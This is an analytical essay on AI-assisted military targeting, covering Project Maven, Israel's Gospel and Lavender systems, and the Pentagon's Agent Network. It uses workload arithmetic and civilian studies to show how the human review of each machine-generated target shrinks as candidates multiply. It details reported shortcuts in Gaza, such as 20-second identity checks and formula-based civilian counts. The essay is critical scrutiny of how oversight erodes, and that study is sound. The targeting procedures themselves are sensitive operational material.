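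A loose cut-off can still be a sensible choice. In the example it finds 10,500 more fighters, and if the list only tells analysts whom to research, a wrong name wastes some of an analyst's time and leads to a death only if the research is too shallow to catch the mistake. A looser cut-off therefore makes the force depend more on careful review, while giving reviewers more names to check.

### From a sensor feed to a strike order

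*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Katrina Manson's 2026 book, traces the American system to 2017, when Marine colonel Drew Cukor began leading a Pentagon project to use software to sort thousands of hours of drone video. The armed forces were recording far more than they could watch. In 2022, a satellite company estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

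The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, first combines the feeds on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision programs, which recognise objects in images, then put a yellow box around each possible target. Early versions of the software analysed each video frame separately. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the boxes flickered in trials in Somalia as the software recognised an object in one frame and missed it in the next. The analysts found this so distracting that they soon stopped using the software.

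A user can check the label on a detection and select it as a target. The software then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user orders the attack from the same screen and watches the result. Senior American officials said that Maven had identified top-priority targets in Iran and helped choose the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

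Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to involve eight or nine separate systems. Cukor recalled that staff had spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If those figures were exact and software did all the collecting, the same people could study about 33 times as many candidates and spend as long analysing each one as before.

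This is the strongest argument for Maven, and CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without a loss of rigour. But its main evidence is the XVIII Airborne Corps's work with a 20-person team, which measures output per person and doesn't show how long the team spent on each detection or how many mistakes it caught. Cukor founded the project, and his percentages are rough figures from memory.

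### Language models and agents

Computer vision can find something shaped like a lorry but cannot show why the lorry matters. The Pentagon has added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help analysts work that out. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that these models can identify patterns over time in thousands of detections. A model might detect that the same few lorries visit a warehouse every second night, even though no single image of them looks suspicious. Batir said the models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible responses. Palantir's documents also describe assistants that answer questions about uploaded files.

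In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that language models in the war in Iran speed up the steps that lead to a decision, rather than finding targets through computer vision. The model was Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon has since told its suppliers to remove Claude from their military products, after Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

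Language models can still add candidates indirectly, by combining detections that meant little separately into a pattern worth investigating. They also change what the reviewer has to check. An analyst can see at once that a yellow box surrounds a tractor, but a mistaken summary of 200 detections looks much like a correct one, and the analyst can only find the mistake by going back to the detections.

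A person using these tools usually starts by looking at the map or asking a question. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), describes a project announced in June 2026 that is meant to remove that step. Agent Network consists of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. They are supposed to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders clear options "within seconds". The department is developing the project with its commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America.

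The Department of War states that Agent Network will not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders will remain in charge of every decision. It promises rigorous testing but does not describe a separate check by an analyst before an option reaches the commander. Agents that scan continuously can also produce options when nobody is free to study them. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* quotes an AI company founder who has watched such systems do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. The article also cites a defence intelligence official from outside the project, who said that tracking every agent's performance across the department is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

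### The reported rates

Officials and journalists have given figures for the increase, but these refer to different stages. The best-known comparison came in 2023 from Aviv Kochavi, who had just retired as head of the Israeli army. He compared the number of targets per year before Gospel with the number per day with it. The 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call reported how many people Lavender had marked. Manson relays estimates for American forces from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. Kraus (2026) reviews her book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* and picks out its figures for Ukraine, where an American corps used Maven to find possible targets for Ukrainian forces.

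| Figure | What it counts | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 a year | New targets in Gaza that analysts produced for the target bank before Gospel | Kochavi, in The Washington Post |
| 100 a day | Targets that Gospel generated | Kochavi, in The Washington Post |
| Up to 37,000 in total | People whom Lavender marked as suspected militants | +972 Magazine and Local Call |
| 70 on some days, 267 on the busiest | "Points of interest" that the corps passed to Ukraine with Maven's help | Kraus |
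| Under 100 a day, then 1,000, then 5,000 | Targets the US was able to hit before computer vision, with it, and with language models as well | Manson |

Kochavi's figures imply a 730-fold increase, but they may not count the same thing. The 50 targets a year were ready for the target bank, so people had already validated them. The machine generated the 100 a day, and analysts may have rejected many of them. If analysts approved only one in four, the army would still have gained 25 targets a day, about 180 times the old rate. The increase is probably very large even on cautious assumptions, although Kochavi was boasting about a system he had promoted. A commander of Unit 8200 said the army used data science to hit 450 targets in the 11-day Gaza war of 2021, or about 41 a day.

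The 37,000 figure is a total, not a daily rate, and it counts people the software had marked, before any approval or strike. Because the army says that Hamas has tens of thousands of militants, a list of that length could be mostly right or mostly wrong, and its size alone does not prove that the cut-off was too low.

The American estimates come from a single unnamed official, and accounts differ on whether they count targets hit or targets processed. In her book, Manson writes that the United States became able to "hit" 1,000 and then 5,000 targets a day. GZERO Media (2026), which interviewed her in May, reports the same numbers as targets that the system could "process", and CSIS describes them as a fivefold gain in speed on top of a tenfold one. The second reading is more plausible, since hitting 5,000 targets in a day takes aircraft and bombs as well as software. American forces struck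 more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war in Iran, according to White House figures cited by the Arms Control Association. That is about 340 a day, so a system that processed 5,000 a day would have produced almost 15 candidates for every target struck.

### The human bottleneck

A targeting process can go no faster than its slowest step. When Israeli analysts were finding about one new target a week in Gaza, the slowest step was the search. An officer could spend three days validating a target without holding up any others. If software generates 100 targets a day, another 300 arrive during those three days, and the officer, working at the same pace, now appears to be the cause of the delay. This is the "human bottleneck" that Yossi Sariel wanted AI to "blast open" in wartime.

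Whether review becomes the slowest step depends on how fast the force can strike. In the first weeks of the war in Gaza, the army was hitting about 460 targets a day, more than Gospel would have produced at Kochavi's rate. Lavender is a clearer case of software producing far more candidates than the army could act on. Its list of 37,000 names would have lasted 80 days at that pace, even if every strike had been aimed at a different person on it. Each day's strikes would therefore have depended on which names the army's analysts could clear.

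A surplus of candidates can lead to more careful selection or to faster approval, depending on what superiors reward. Analysts only have to clear as many targets as the force can strike, so a commander could raise the cut-off and keep only the best-supported candidates. Reviews could then take as long as before, or even longer. But a commander who regards every unexamined candidate as an enemy left free to attack will want the reviewers to hurry.

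The tools and staffing have tended to favour faster approval. In 2023 and 2024, Manson studied the Maven team's own model of a targeting decision, which involved people at six steps. She told Hendrix that computers were replacing them at three steps and that the human role was becoming supervisory at one. The remaining human steps stand out more as the other steps speed up. Maven's interface also makes it very easy to accept a detection. GZERO Media reports that an Army artillery targeter who was initially sceptical described clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little indication of why the software had flagged them.

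In Israel, the number of people able to question the software may have fallen as its output grew. Sariel predicted in his book that AI could replace 80 per cent of foreign-language intelligence analysts within five years. Under his command, Unit 8200 cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders whom colleagues saw as resistant to AI, according to people who spoke to the Post. One of them said that by October 2023, 60 per cent of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technical jobs, twice the share of a decade earlier. When a system built by engineers flags a suspicious phone call, somebody who knows Arabic and Gaza still has to judge whether the caller was talking about a bomb or a watermelon. An order to spend less time on each call takes effect the same day, years before the unit could train more people to do this work.

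## What happens to review time when candidates outnumber reviewers

A team of reviewers has a fixed number of working hours in a day, so the time it can give each candidate falls as candidates multiply. Whether the team can keep up depends on the number of reviewers on duty (c), the number of candidates arriving per hour (λ, the Greek letter lambda) and the hours a reviewer spends on each one (s). Every hour the candidates bring λ × s hours of work, and the reviewers can do c hours of it. The load is the first divided by the second:

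load = λ × s ÷ c

Ten reviewers who spend half an hour on each candidate can clear 20 an hour. If 25 arrive each hour, the load (arrivals divided by review capacity) is 1.25, and the backlog grows by five candidates an hour. The backlog grows without limit as long as the load stays above 1.

Delays begin well before that, because candidates arrive in bursts and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and widely varying review times, the average wait before a review starts is s × load ÷ (1 − load). For half-hour reviews, that is half an hour at a load of 0.5, four and a half hours at 0.9, and nine and a half hours at 0.95. Waits are shorter for a larger team sharing one queue, but they still rise steeply near a load of 1. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, describe the same problem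 in hospitals, which run close to capacity to spread their fixed costs over more patients. A commander hunting mobile launchers therefore has reason to want shorter reviews even when the team keeps up on average.

### Four ways to reduce the load

A hypothetical command keeps 20 reviewers on duty around the clock, which takes at least 60 people on eight-hour shifts. The reviewers have a combined 28,800 working minutes a day, and the command would like them to spend 30 minutes on each candidate.

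| Candidates a day | Load at 30 minutes each | Added to the backlog daily | Most time available for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.52 | None | 57.6 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1.04 | 40 | 28.8 minutes |
| 5,000 | 5.21 | 4,040 | 5.8 minutes |

At 5,000 candidates a day, the command could put 105 reviewers on duty, or it could accept only 960 candidates, for example by raising the software's cut-off score. Reviewers could instead do all the same checks on each candidate in under six minutes, or skip some. Skipping checks may not be enough. If the half-hour consists of ten minutes on the machine's evidence, ten on independent sources and ten on who lives nearby, dropping the last two still leaves 1.74 times as much work as the reviewers can do, so they would also have to hurry the remaining check.

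These are the only options, because the formula has no other terms. If a command lets the backlog grow, the oldest candidates go out of date and nobody reviews them. The effect is the same as accepting fewer candidates, except that nobody chooses which to drop.

Israel seems to have added staff and started early when preparing targets for its 2026 campaign against Iran. Ynetnews' *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran* reports that military intelligence expanded its targeting teams to hundreds of people and spent many months building the list. Work done in advance doesn't take up staff time during the war. But the number of targets also grew by hundreds of per cent in less than a year, and the article doesn't report how much the staff grew, so the time available per target may have risen or fallen. The teams also had to update targets during the fighting, sometimes shortly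 before a strike, because Iran kept moving headquarters, missiles and officials.

American advocates of the technology more often promise that it will reduce the number of staff needed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect AI to let commands plan air missions and ammunition supply with fewer people, without losing quality or human judgment. They take as their model the XVIII Airborne Corps, whose team of 20 matched the 2003 cell of 2,000 people.

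If the 2,000 people in the 2003 cell spent only 3 per cent of their time on analysis, the share Drew Cukor recalled from before Maven, their analysis was roughly the full-time work of 60 people. A team of 20 that did nothing but analyse the same number of targets would give each one only a third as much analysis. The old cell may have wasted much of that effort, and many of the 2,000 were support staff. Still, even if software removes all the clerical work, there can be less time for judgment if the command also removes most of the people.

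### A thousand decisions in an hour

The corps's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour sets an upper limit on review time. Twenty people have 72,000 seconds between them in an hour, or 72 seconds for each decision. If two people must look at every candidate, each has 36 seconds. To give each decision ten minutes of one person's time, the corps would need 167 people.

The calculation assumes that the same 20 people would make all the decisions. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) attributes the goal to Army leaders' plans for "firing units", which could involve many more people than one targeting cell. The decisions could also be the last step for targets that others have studied for weeks. Then 72 seconds might be enough to confirm that nothing has changed, but for new detections that time would allow little more than a look at the picture.

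The same corps's daily figures also imply less staff time per target as the number of targets rises. With 20 people on duty at all hours, its team would have up to 8.7 hours of staff time for each of the 55 targets it once processed in a day, and 5.8 minutes for each of the 5,000 that officials thought AI could make possible. If the team had 20 members in total, working 12-hour shifts, both figures would halve. Probasco also found that General Erik Kurilla, who commanded the corps during the early experiments, judged the project's leaders by the efficiency of targeting. That gave them a good reason to remove wasted steps, but measuring efficiency does not show whether the minutes removed were wasted or useful.

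### Eight hours per target in Gaza

The best-known reports of very short reviews come from Gaza, where an Israeli officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person the software had marked. The published numbers don't support the obvious explanation, a shortage of staff.

The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war, but doesn't say how long their shifts were. If each soldier worked 12 hours a day, the centre had 3,600 staff-hours a day, or 97,200 in the 27 days from 7 October to 2 November 2023. The army counted 12,000 targets in that time, so there were about 8 staff-hours per target. With eight-hour shifts, there would have been 5.4.

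The 12,000 were targets that forces struck, and the centre probably produced fewer than that during the war. Press reports were inconsistent on this point. A headline in Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* says the army identified 12,000 targets, while the article says it struck them. The Times of Israel and Defense Mirror's *Over 12,000 Targets in Gaza Attacked* both relay the army's statement that it had attacked more than 12,000 targets, and both give a separate figure of about 1,200 for new targets.

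It is unclear how much smaller. The Times of Israel links the 1,200 to the ground offensive, which was then a week old. That would be about 170 a day, close to the average of 150 a day that Ynetnews reports. But a senior intelligence official quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023) said the army was generating and striking 90 per cent of these targets in real time, which implies almost 10,000 new ones. The official may have been counting stored targets that the centre had updated. By 14 December the total had passed 22,000 strikes, according to *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023).

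| What is counted | Number of targets | Staff-hours for each |
|---|---|---|
| All strikes to 2 November | 12,000 in 27 days | 8 |
| Targets found in real time, by the official's 90 per cent | 9,900 in 27 days | 10 |
| Targets produced, according to Ynetnews | 150 a day | 24 |
| New targets in the ground offensive, according to The Times of Israel | 1,200 in 7 days | 21 |
| All strikes to 14 December | 22,000 in 69 days | 11 |

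All five results assume 300 people working 12-hour shifts. They are upper limits on review time, because the same people also searched for targets, wrote folders and passed information to troops. But even if they spent only a tenth of their hours reviewing, they would still have about 49 minutes for each of the first 12,000 strikes. That average falls within the Post's range of three minutes to five hours for vetting one recommendation.

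In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before a strike. They base this on the Post's investigation, which only partly supports it. The investigation gives three minutes as the shortest vetting time, but it also describes strikes on people whom nobody had vetted. An average of 8 staff-hours doesn't settle the matter either, because it could combine long reviews of command posts with very short ones of junior fighters.

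### How some reviews could still take seconds

Reviews may have been short because analysts screened many candidates for every strike. With 20 candidates per strike, the 8 staff-hours would allow 24 minutes for each. But the number of candidates alone cannot explain 20-second reviews, which would require about 1,460 candidates per strike, or 17.5 million in total, roughly eight times the population of Gaza. The centre's staff could also have reviewed all 37,000 names reportedly on Lavender's list in about ten days, spending an hour on each, if they had done nothing else. At 20 seconds a name, the 150 people on one shift would have finished the list in less than an hour and a half.

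Senior reviewers are a more likely bottleneck than junior analysts, since Israeli rules require an authorised officer to approve each identification. At about 450 targets a day, ten such officers working 12 hours each would have 16 minutes per target, and three would have less than five. Adding junior analysts would shorten that time further, because the same few officers would have more targets to review.

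Review time can also fall below the average during peak periods. Adam Raz, an Israeli historian who interviewed soldiers and commanders, calculated for the Post that the army was hitting roughly two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. With 150 people on duty, that pace allows 75 minutes of staff time for each target. But if one officer must approve every target, that officer has 30 seconds for each. Even in a well-staffed centre, approvals could therefore be very hurried at certain desks and hours. However, Raz's figure counts hits, and officers may have approved many of those targets hours or months earlier.

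Deadlines can shorten a review even when the load is low. Ynetnews describes an anti-tank squad that was about to fire on Israeli troops. A sensor detected the squad, intelligence staff checked other sources, and a jet destroyed it, all within six minutes. Even with many more analysts, that decision could not have waited an hour. Staff also spend time rechecking stored targets. According to The Jerusalem Post, they do this close to a strike to confirm that the military object is still there and no civilians have moved in. In a war fought partly from a target bank, these rechecks would use many of the hours that the calculation assigns to new candidates.

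The remaining explanation is that a command chose to check less. Someone familiar with Israeli practice told the Post that staff halved the intelligence work on Lavender's suggestions at the start of the war and sometimes did none. A command can make that choice even when analysts have time for a fuller check, if it thinks a junior fighter doesn't justify the work.

The targeting unit's peacetime record shows how such a view might develop. The Jerusalem Post reports that before 2019 the unit found and approved about 10 targets in 10 days, and by 2023 about 100 in the same time. The newspaper presents the gain as a chance to pursue people the unit would once have ignored, such as a low-level fighter known only to be near a partly hidden green and orange wall. The unit used at least part of the time it saved to pursue additional, less important targets, when it could have spent that time reviewing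 the important ones for longer.

### What people do when they have less time

No military has published measurements of how its target reviewers behave under heavy workloads. The closest evidence comes from civilian jobs in which people judge or process many cases in a row.

Patent examiners provide the largest body of data. An examiner searches earlier patents and publications to decide whether an invention is new and not obvious. American examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, and the US Patent Office gives them less time as they rise in rank. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents has 45.1 hours per application at the lowest grade in the study and 23.4 at the highest. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) used records of 1.4 million applications to track how the decisions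 of about 9,000 examiners changed as they were promoted. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners were not receiving better ones.

As their review time roughly halved, the same examiners' approval rates rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 68 per cent. They also searched less and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work. Frakes and Wasserman found that patents granted after these promotions were less likely to win approval in Europe and Japan, where examiners spend more effort on each application. This suggests that at least some of the extra approvals were mistakes. Promotion changes other things too, and the last two steps also reduce supervision. But approval rates also rose at the earlier steps and fell again as examiners spent years at the same grade, which is hard to explain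 by seniority or laziness alone.

The study is strong evidence that experienced professionals check less when they have less time, even when they still have many hours for each case. It is weaker evidence about which mistakes target reviewers would make. American law presumes that a patent application is valid, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse must grant it. The Israeli army's written rules instead require an analyst to establish that an object is a military target, so a reviewer who followed them under time pressure would reject more candidates and miss more real targets. But haste would lead to wrongful approvals if accepting the machine's suggestion took one click while rejecting it meant explaining the decision to a superior.

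Quick reviews can also end in refusal, as in a case involving the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged mismatches between patients' diagnoses and the procedures Cigna accepted for them. Former employees said doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that 50 took ten seconds. Cigna called that description incorrect and said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings.

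At 1.2 seconds each, the denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Ten minutes each would have taken 50,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 145 doctors for those two months. Cigna had designed the process to skip file review, so the doctors were not cutting it short to keep up with a growing queue. Alan Muney, the executive whose team created the system, said manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors. Cigna did still send each doctor a monthly scorecard of cases handled.

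Cigna's process for denying bills is the closest civilian parallel to an officer approving a batch of machine-generated candidates, and it shows that people can keep signing off on cases after they have stopped examining them. The parallel is weaker on the consequences of a mistake. Most of the denied bills were for a few hundred dollars, and patients could appeal. One had a denial overturned seven months after his blood test. Commanders know that a wrongful strike is irreversible, which should make them less willing to remove the review. However, Cigna expected 5 per cent of patients to appeal, and those appeals could reveal some of its mistakes, whereas a targeting staff may never learn of its own.

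Hospital workers adjust their pace to their workload without being told to. Kc and Terwiesch studied about 3,000 heart and chest surgery patients at an American teaching hospital, along with more than 17,000 requests for porters to move patients. When the load on porters rose by 20 per cent, they completed each trip half a minute faster, or about 3 per cent. When the load on the surgery unit rose by 10 per cent, patients went home more than two days earlier, which shortened the average stay by about 20 per cent.

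The difference may come from how much discretion each job allows. A porter has finished when the patient arrives, but doctors must judge when a patient is well enough to leave, and they can judge differently when beds are short. Target reviewers, like the doctors, must judge when they have checked a candidate enough. If discretion does explain the difference, reviewers may work faster as the queue grows without noticing any change in their standards.

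The surgery unit couldn't keep up the faster pace. After a week with a load 1 per cent above average, patients stayed almost six hours longer. A 10 per cent increase in this accumulated overwork was associated with a 2 per cent rise in the risk of death, and early discharge was also associated with a small rise in that risk. These links come from hospital records rather than an experiment, so sicker patients or other changes in busy weeks may explain part of them. The finding about fatigue is still relevant to a targeting centre in its fourth week of continuous work. The load formula treats s as fixed, but tired reviewers may need longer for each candidate just when the queue is longest.

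Only one small experiment, with radiologists, varied reading speed directly. Five radiologists each read 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed, and four of the five did worse at double speed. Searching an image for a faint sign of disease is much like searching one for a sign of civilian life near a target, so the result probably applies to that part of a review. But the experiment tested only five people, who worked without machine advice, and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

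Evidence from everyday practice is less alarming. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) covers a two-year study at a London teaching hospital, in which speed seemed to matter less than other human and technical causes of error. Both findings can be true, because radiologists in ordinary work can read easy scans quickly and slow down for hard ones, while those in the experiment had to hurry with every scan. Reviewers may therefore work fast with few extra errors if they control the pace, which they can't do when they must clear 1,000 candidates by morning.

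### How busy an operator can be

Military researchers have studied a related limit on how many drones or missiles one person can supervise. A simple estimate divides the time a drone can fly unattended by the time the operator needs for each intervention, and adds one. If a drone flies alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, an operator could in theory handle ten.

The estimate assumes that no two drones need attention at the same time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that any prediction must include the time drones spend waiting for their operator, because a long enough wait could cause the system to fail. Operators also need time to remember what each drone was doing when they return to it. A targeting analyst who switches between a warehouse, a launcher and a suspected fighter has the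 same problem, and the minutes spent recalling the details of each target leave less time to review it.

Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* treats the work as a flow of tasks, so designers can track each person's workload as well as the progress of the mission. The same method would suit a targeting centre, where candidates pass from one person to the next. It would show which desk had the highest load, which can't be seen from a total headcount like the 300 in Gaza.

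Cummings and Guerlain tested how many simulated missiles one person could supervise at once. Their participants, 42 members of the US Navy, had to redirect missiles in flight to urgent targets while doing other tasks. Performance was significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. The researchers proposed that performance is likely to suffer once an operator is busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

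That threshold applies only roughly to target review. The missile operators could not choose when they had to respond, while an analyst with a queue of folders can at least finish one before opening the next. The threshold fits dynamic targeting better, because new detections interrupt the analyst's work. A command that planned for the 70 per cent limit would count on fewer working minutes than its roster suggests, so its 20 reviewers could spend about 20 minutes on each of 1,000 candidates a day, or about four minutes on each of 5,000.

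## Which checks were reportedly dropped in Gaza

Israeli soldiers and intelligence officers have described checks that the army shortened or skipped in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The best-known account is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972 Magazine and Local Call and based on interviews with six intelligence officers who had used AI to produce human targets during the war. Four months earlier, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. Dwoskin (2024) interviewed more than a dozen people for *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, published in The Washington Post.

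Most of these witnesses are anonymous because Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without government approval. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the same person spoke to two newspapers. The Guardian's coverage of the Lavender story is not separate confirmation, because +972 had shared its interviews with the paper (Fortune, 2024). The Post did its own reporting and heard of some of the same practices. The claims cover different weeks and kinds of target.

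| Check | Reported change | Who described it | Period and targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pieces of human-derived intelligence | Cut to one | Two people, in The Washington Post | From the start of the war; people flagged by Lavender |
| Reading the raw intelligence | No longer required | Several of the six officers, in Abraham | From about two weeks into the war; suspected junior fighters |
| Confirming identity | About 20 seconds, to establish that the person was male | One senior officer, in +972 Magazine; another person described a male-only check to The Washington Post | Early in the war, or "at certain times"; mainly suspected junior fighters |
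| Analysts' vetting of suggestions | Three minutes to five hours | The Washington Post, which gives no number of sources | Early days of the war; suggestions from Gospel and Lavender |
| Confirming that the person is at home | Sometimes skipped just before the strike | At least three officers, in Abraham | Family homes; no dates given |
| Counting the civilians present | Replaced by a formula | Officers in Abraham; one soldier, in The Washington Post | Family homes; about 50 buildings in northern Gaza |
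| Assessing the result of the strike | Dropped | Officers in Abraham | Suspected junior fighters |

### Whether the person was a fighter

In earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes mainly if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to "incriminate" the person, which meant cross-checking the evidence that he held a senior post in Hamas's military wing, finding his address and contact details, and working out when he was at home. Intelligence staff could do this by hand for a few dozen names. After 7 October, the officers told Abraham, the army decided to treat every member of the military wing as a human target, regardless of rank, and the list grew to tens of thousands.

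At the start of the war, the army also relaxed its rule for confirming Lavender's predictions. The Washington Post reports that the army cut the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence analysts needed from two to one. The newspaper doesn't explain whether "human-derived" means reports from informants or any finding by a human analyst.

Suppose that each source would wrongly confirm one innocent person in ten as a target. Two independent sources would both do so for only one in a hundred, so removing the second source would result in ten times as many wrongly confirmed targets. The difference is smaller if both sources repeat the same rumour. Even if Lavender's prediction is counted as the second source, it may repeat a mistake in the intelligence the army already holds, because the software works from that intelligence. One intelligence officer said that some poorly trained soldiers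 in the army's Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all.

The officers who spoke to Abraham also said that, about two weeks into the war, the army began letting officers adopt the Lavender system's lists without asking why it had chosen a name or reading the intelligence behind the choice. Intelligence staff had first checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and found that it had identified 90 per cent correctly. The officers said they then had to treat its output much like an order.

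Checking a sample is a reasonable way to measure a system's average error, but it doesn't identify which of the other names are wrong. The result also holds only for lists made in the same way. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, staff attacked people with lower scores. At times the list then included police and civil defence workers. The 90 per cent accuracy figure would not apply to those extra names.

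It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham describes the result once as accuracy about affiliation with Hamas and once as accuracy about membership of its military wing. Hamas governed Gaza, so a clerk could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender objected that the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, the share of people who were not fighters was higher than 10 per cent.

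The 20-second figure comes from B.'s description of his own work. +972 Magazine reports that he spent about that long on each person and did dozens a day. He checked only whether the target was a man, because Hamas's military wing has no women and a woman's name on the list pointed to a mistake. B. said it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one, which suggests that he was listening to phone calls. He described his own contribution as "zero added value". Officers had checked more at first, he said, but dropped the extra checks once the machine seemed to be right most of the time.

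This check could catch an error only if the person wrongly listed was a woman. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 names, 100 are wrong. If 50 of the wrong names belong to women, the check removes them and cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. If only ten do, the rate falls only to about 9 per cent. The officers often described mistakes that nothing in the procedure would have caught, because the person wrongly listed was male. Examples included a son or older brother who had been given a fighter's phone, and a man with the same name and nickname as a fighter.

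Checking 60 people at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes, so a long queue does not explain the short check unless other duties filled B.'s day. Another officer defended checking less, arguing that an intelligence officer's time was worth spending on senior commanders, but that for a junior fighter the army should accept the machine's margin of error, including the civilians it would kill by mistake.

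The 20 seconds covered only checking the target's identity. Permission to bomb still depended on an estimate of civilian harm, and other staff had to locate the person and choose a weapon. B.'s figure therefore leaves out some of the human time spent on a strike, though people often repeat it as the total.

Analysts at the army's target centre took between three minutes and five hours to vet a suggestion from Gospel or Lavender, according to The Washington Post. The Post gave no average, so it is unclear whether three minutes was common or rare. Even the shortest time is nine times as long as B.'s. Both reports could be accurate if different units followed different practices, or if the long reviews were of commanders and command posts. A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that a person looked at each building Gospel suggested before an attack but didn't need to spend much time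 on it.

The officers' dates don't fully agree. The army reportedly approved the use of Lavender's lists around 21 October. One officer said the mass bombing of junior fighters lasted only a week or two from the start of the war, and the army then stopped it mainly to save bombs. Another said the army began tracking everyone on the list a few weeks into the war, once ground brigades had entered Gaza. The male-only check may therefore have been the standard for a few days or for several weeks. Nobody has published how many people the army killed after that check. +972 Magazine reported that by April 2024 the army had stopped producing junior targets in bulk, partly because of American pressure.

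### Where the person was, and who else was there

Soldiers used software to compare live photographs of people inside their homes with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. An intelligence officer told The Washington Post that the matches appeared to be accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed that the people were still active members, which face recognition cannot show.

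The target may also have left the building before the strike. The tracking tool "Where's Daddy?" alerted an officer when a marked person came home, but the aircraft sometimes arrived hours later. One officer told Abraham that staff had located a man at home at 8 pm, but the air force bombed the house at 3 am, after he and his family had moved elsewhere. Two other families with children were in the building. Three officers said they had witnessed a case in which the army bombed a private home and the target was not there. One source said staff only sometimes rechecked the target's location. Studying a target's file more carefully in the morning would not have prevented such a strike, because the missing check was to confirm his location just before the bombing.

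In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a lot of time checking how many people were in a house. The officers said that software now took the number of residents from before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly fled. If half had left, a house with ten residents was counted as having five. To save time, nobody watched the house to check the estimate.

One soldier told The Washington Post that his unit had orders to use a similar method for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated how many people were present from the number of phones connecting to a nearby mast, then divided that estimate by the district's normal population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the system showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The method did not account for phones that were switched off or out of power, or for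 children without phones. The soldier thought that calling residents would have been more accurate, but it would have taken far longer.

An average that is accurate for a whole district can be wrong for every building in it. Suppose four blocks normally house 40 people each and three-quarters of the residents have left. The formula estimates ten people in each block. If the 40 who stayed have gathered in the block with the best cellar, that block holds 40 people and the other three are empty. One of the officers said the army had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

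After a strike, the army also used to check whether it had killed the intended person and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to the phone calls of bereaved relatives. Officers told Abraham that the army dropped this check for junior fighters marked by AI, to save time. Staff learned from the air force whether the building had blown up, then moved on. The army therefore lost evidence that would have shown whether its 90 per cent figure was still accurate.

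### The Israeli army's reply

The IDF calls the allegations about its software completely false. It says its rules require an analyst to examine a target independently, an intelligence officer to approve it and a commander to make a separate decision. It says they also require an individual assessment of each strike's expected military gain and civilian harm.

Much of the army's statement could be true alongside the officers' testimony. None of the officers described software launching a strike without a human decision. B.'s targets still needed a civilian harm estimate, and the buildings with a green light went to a commander. But a commander's separate decision can rest on an identification that took 20 seconds. The army also uses the present tense and says it updates its procedures as needed, so its statement doesn't establish which instructions a target room followed in late October 2023.

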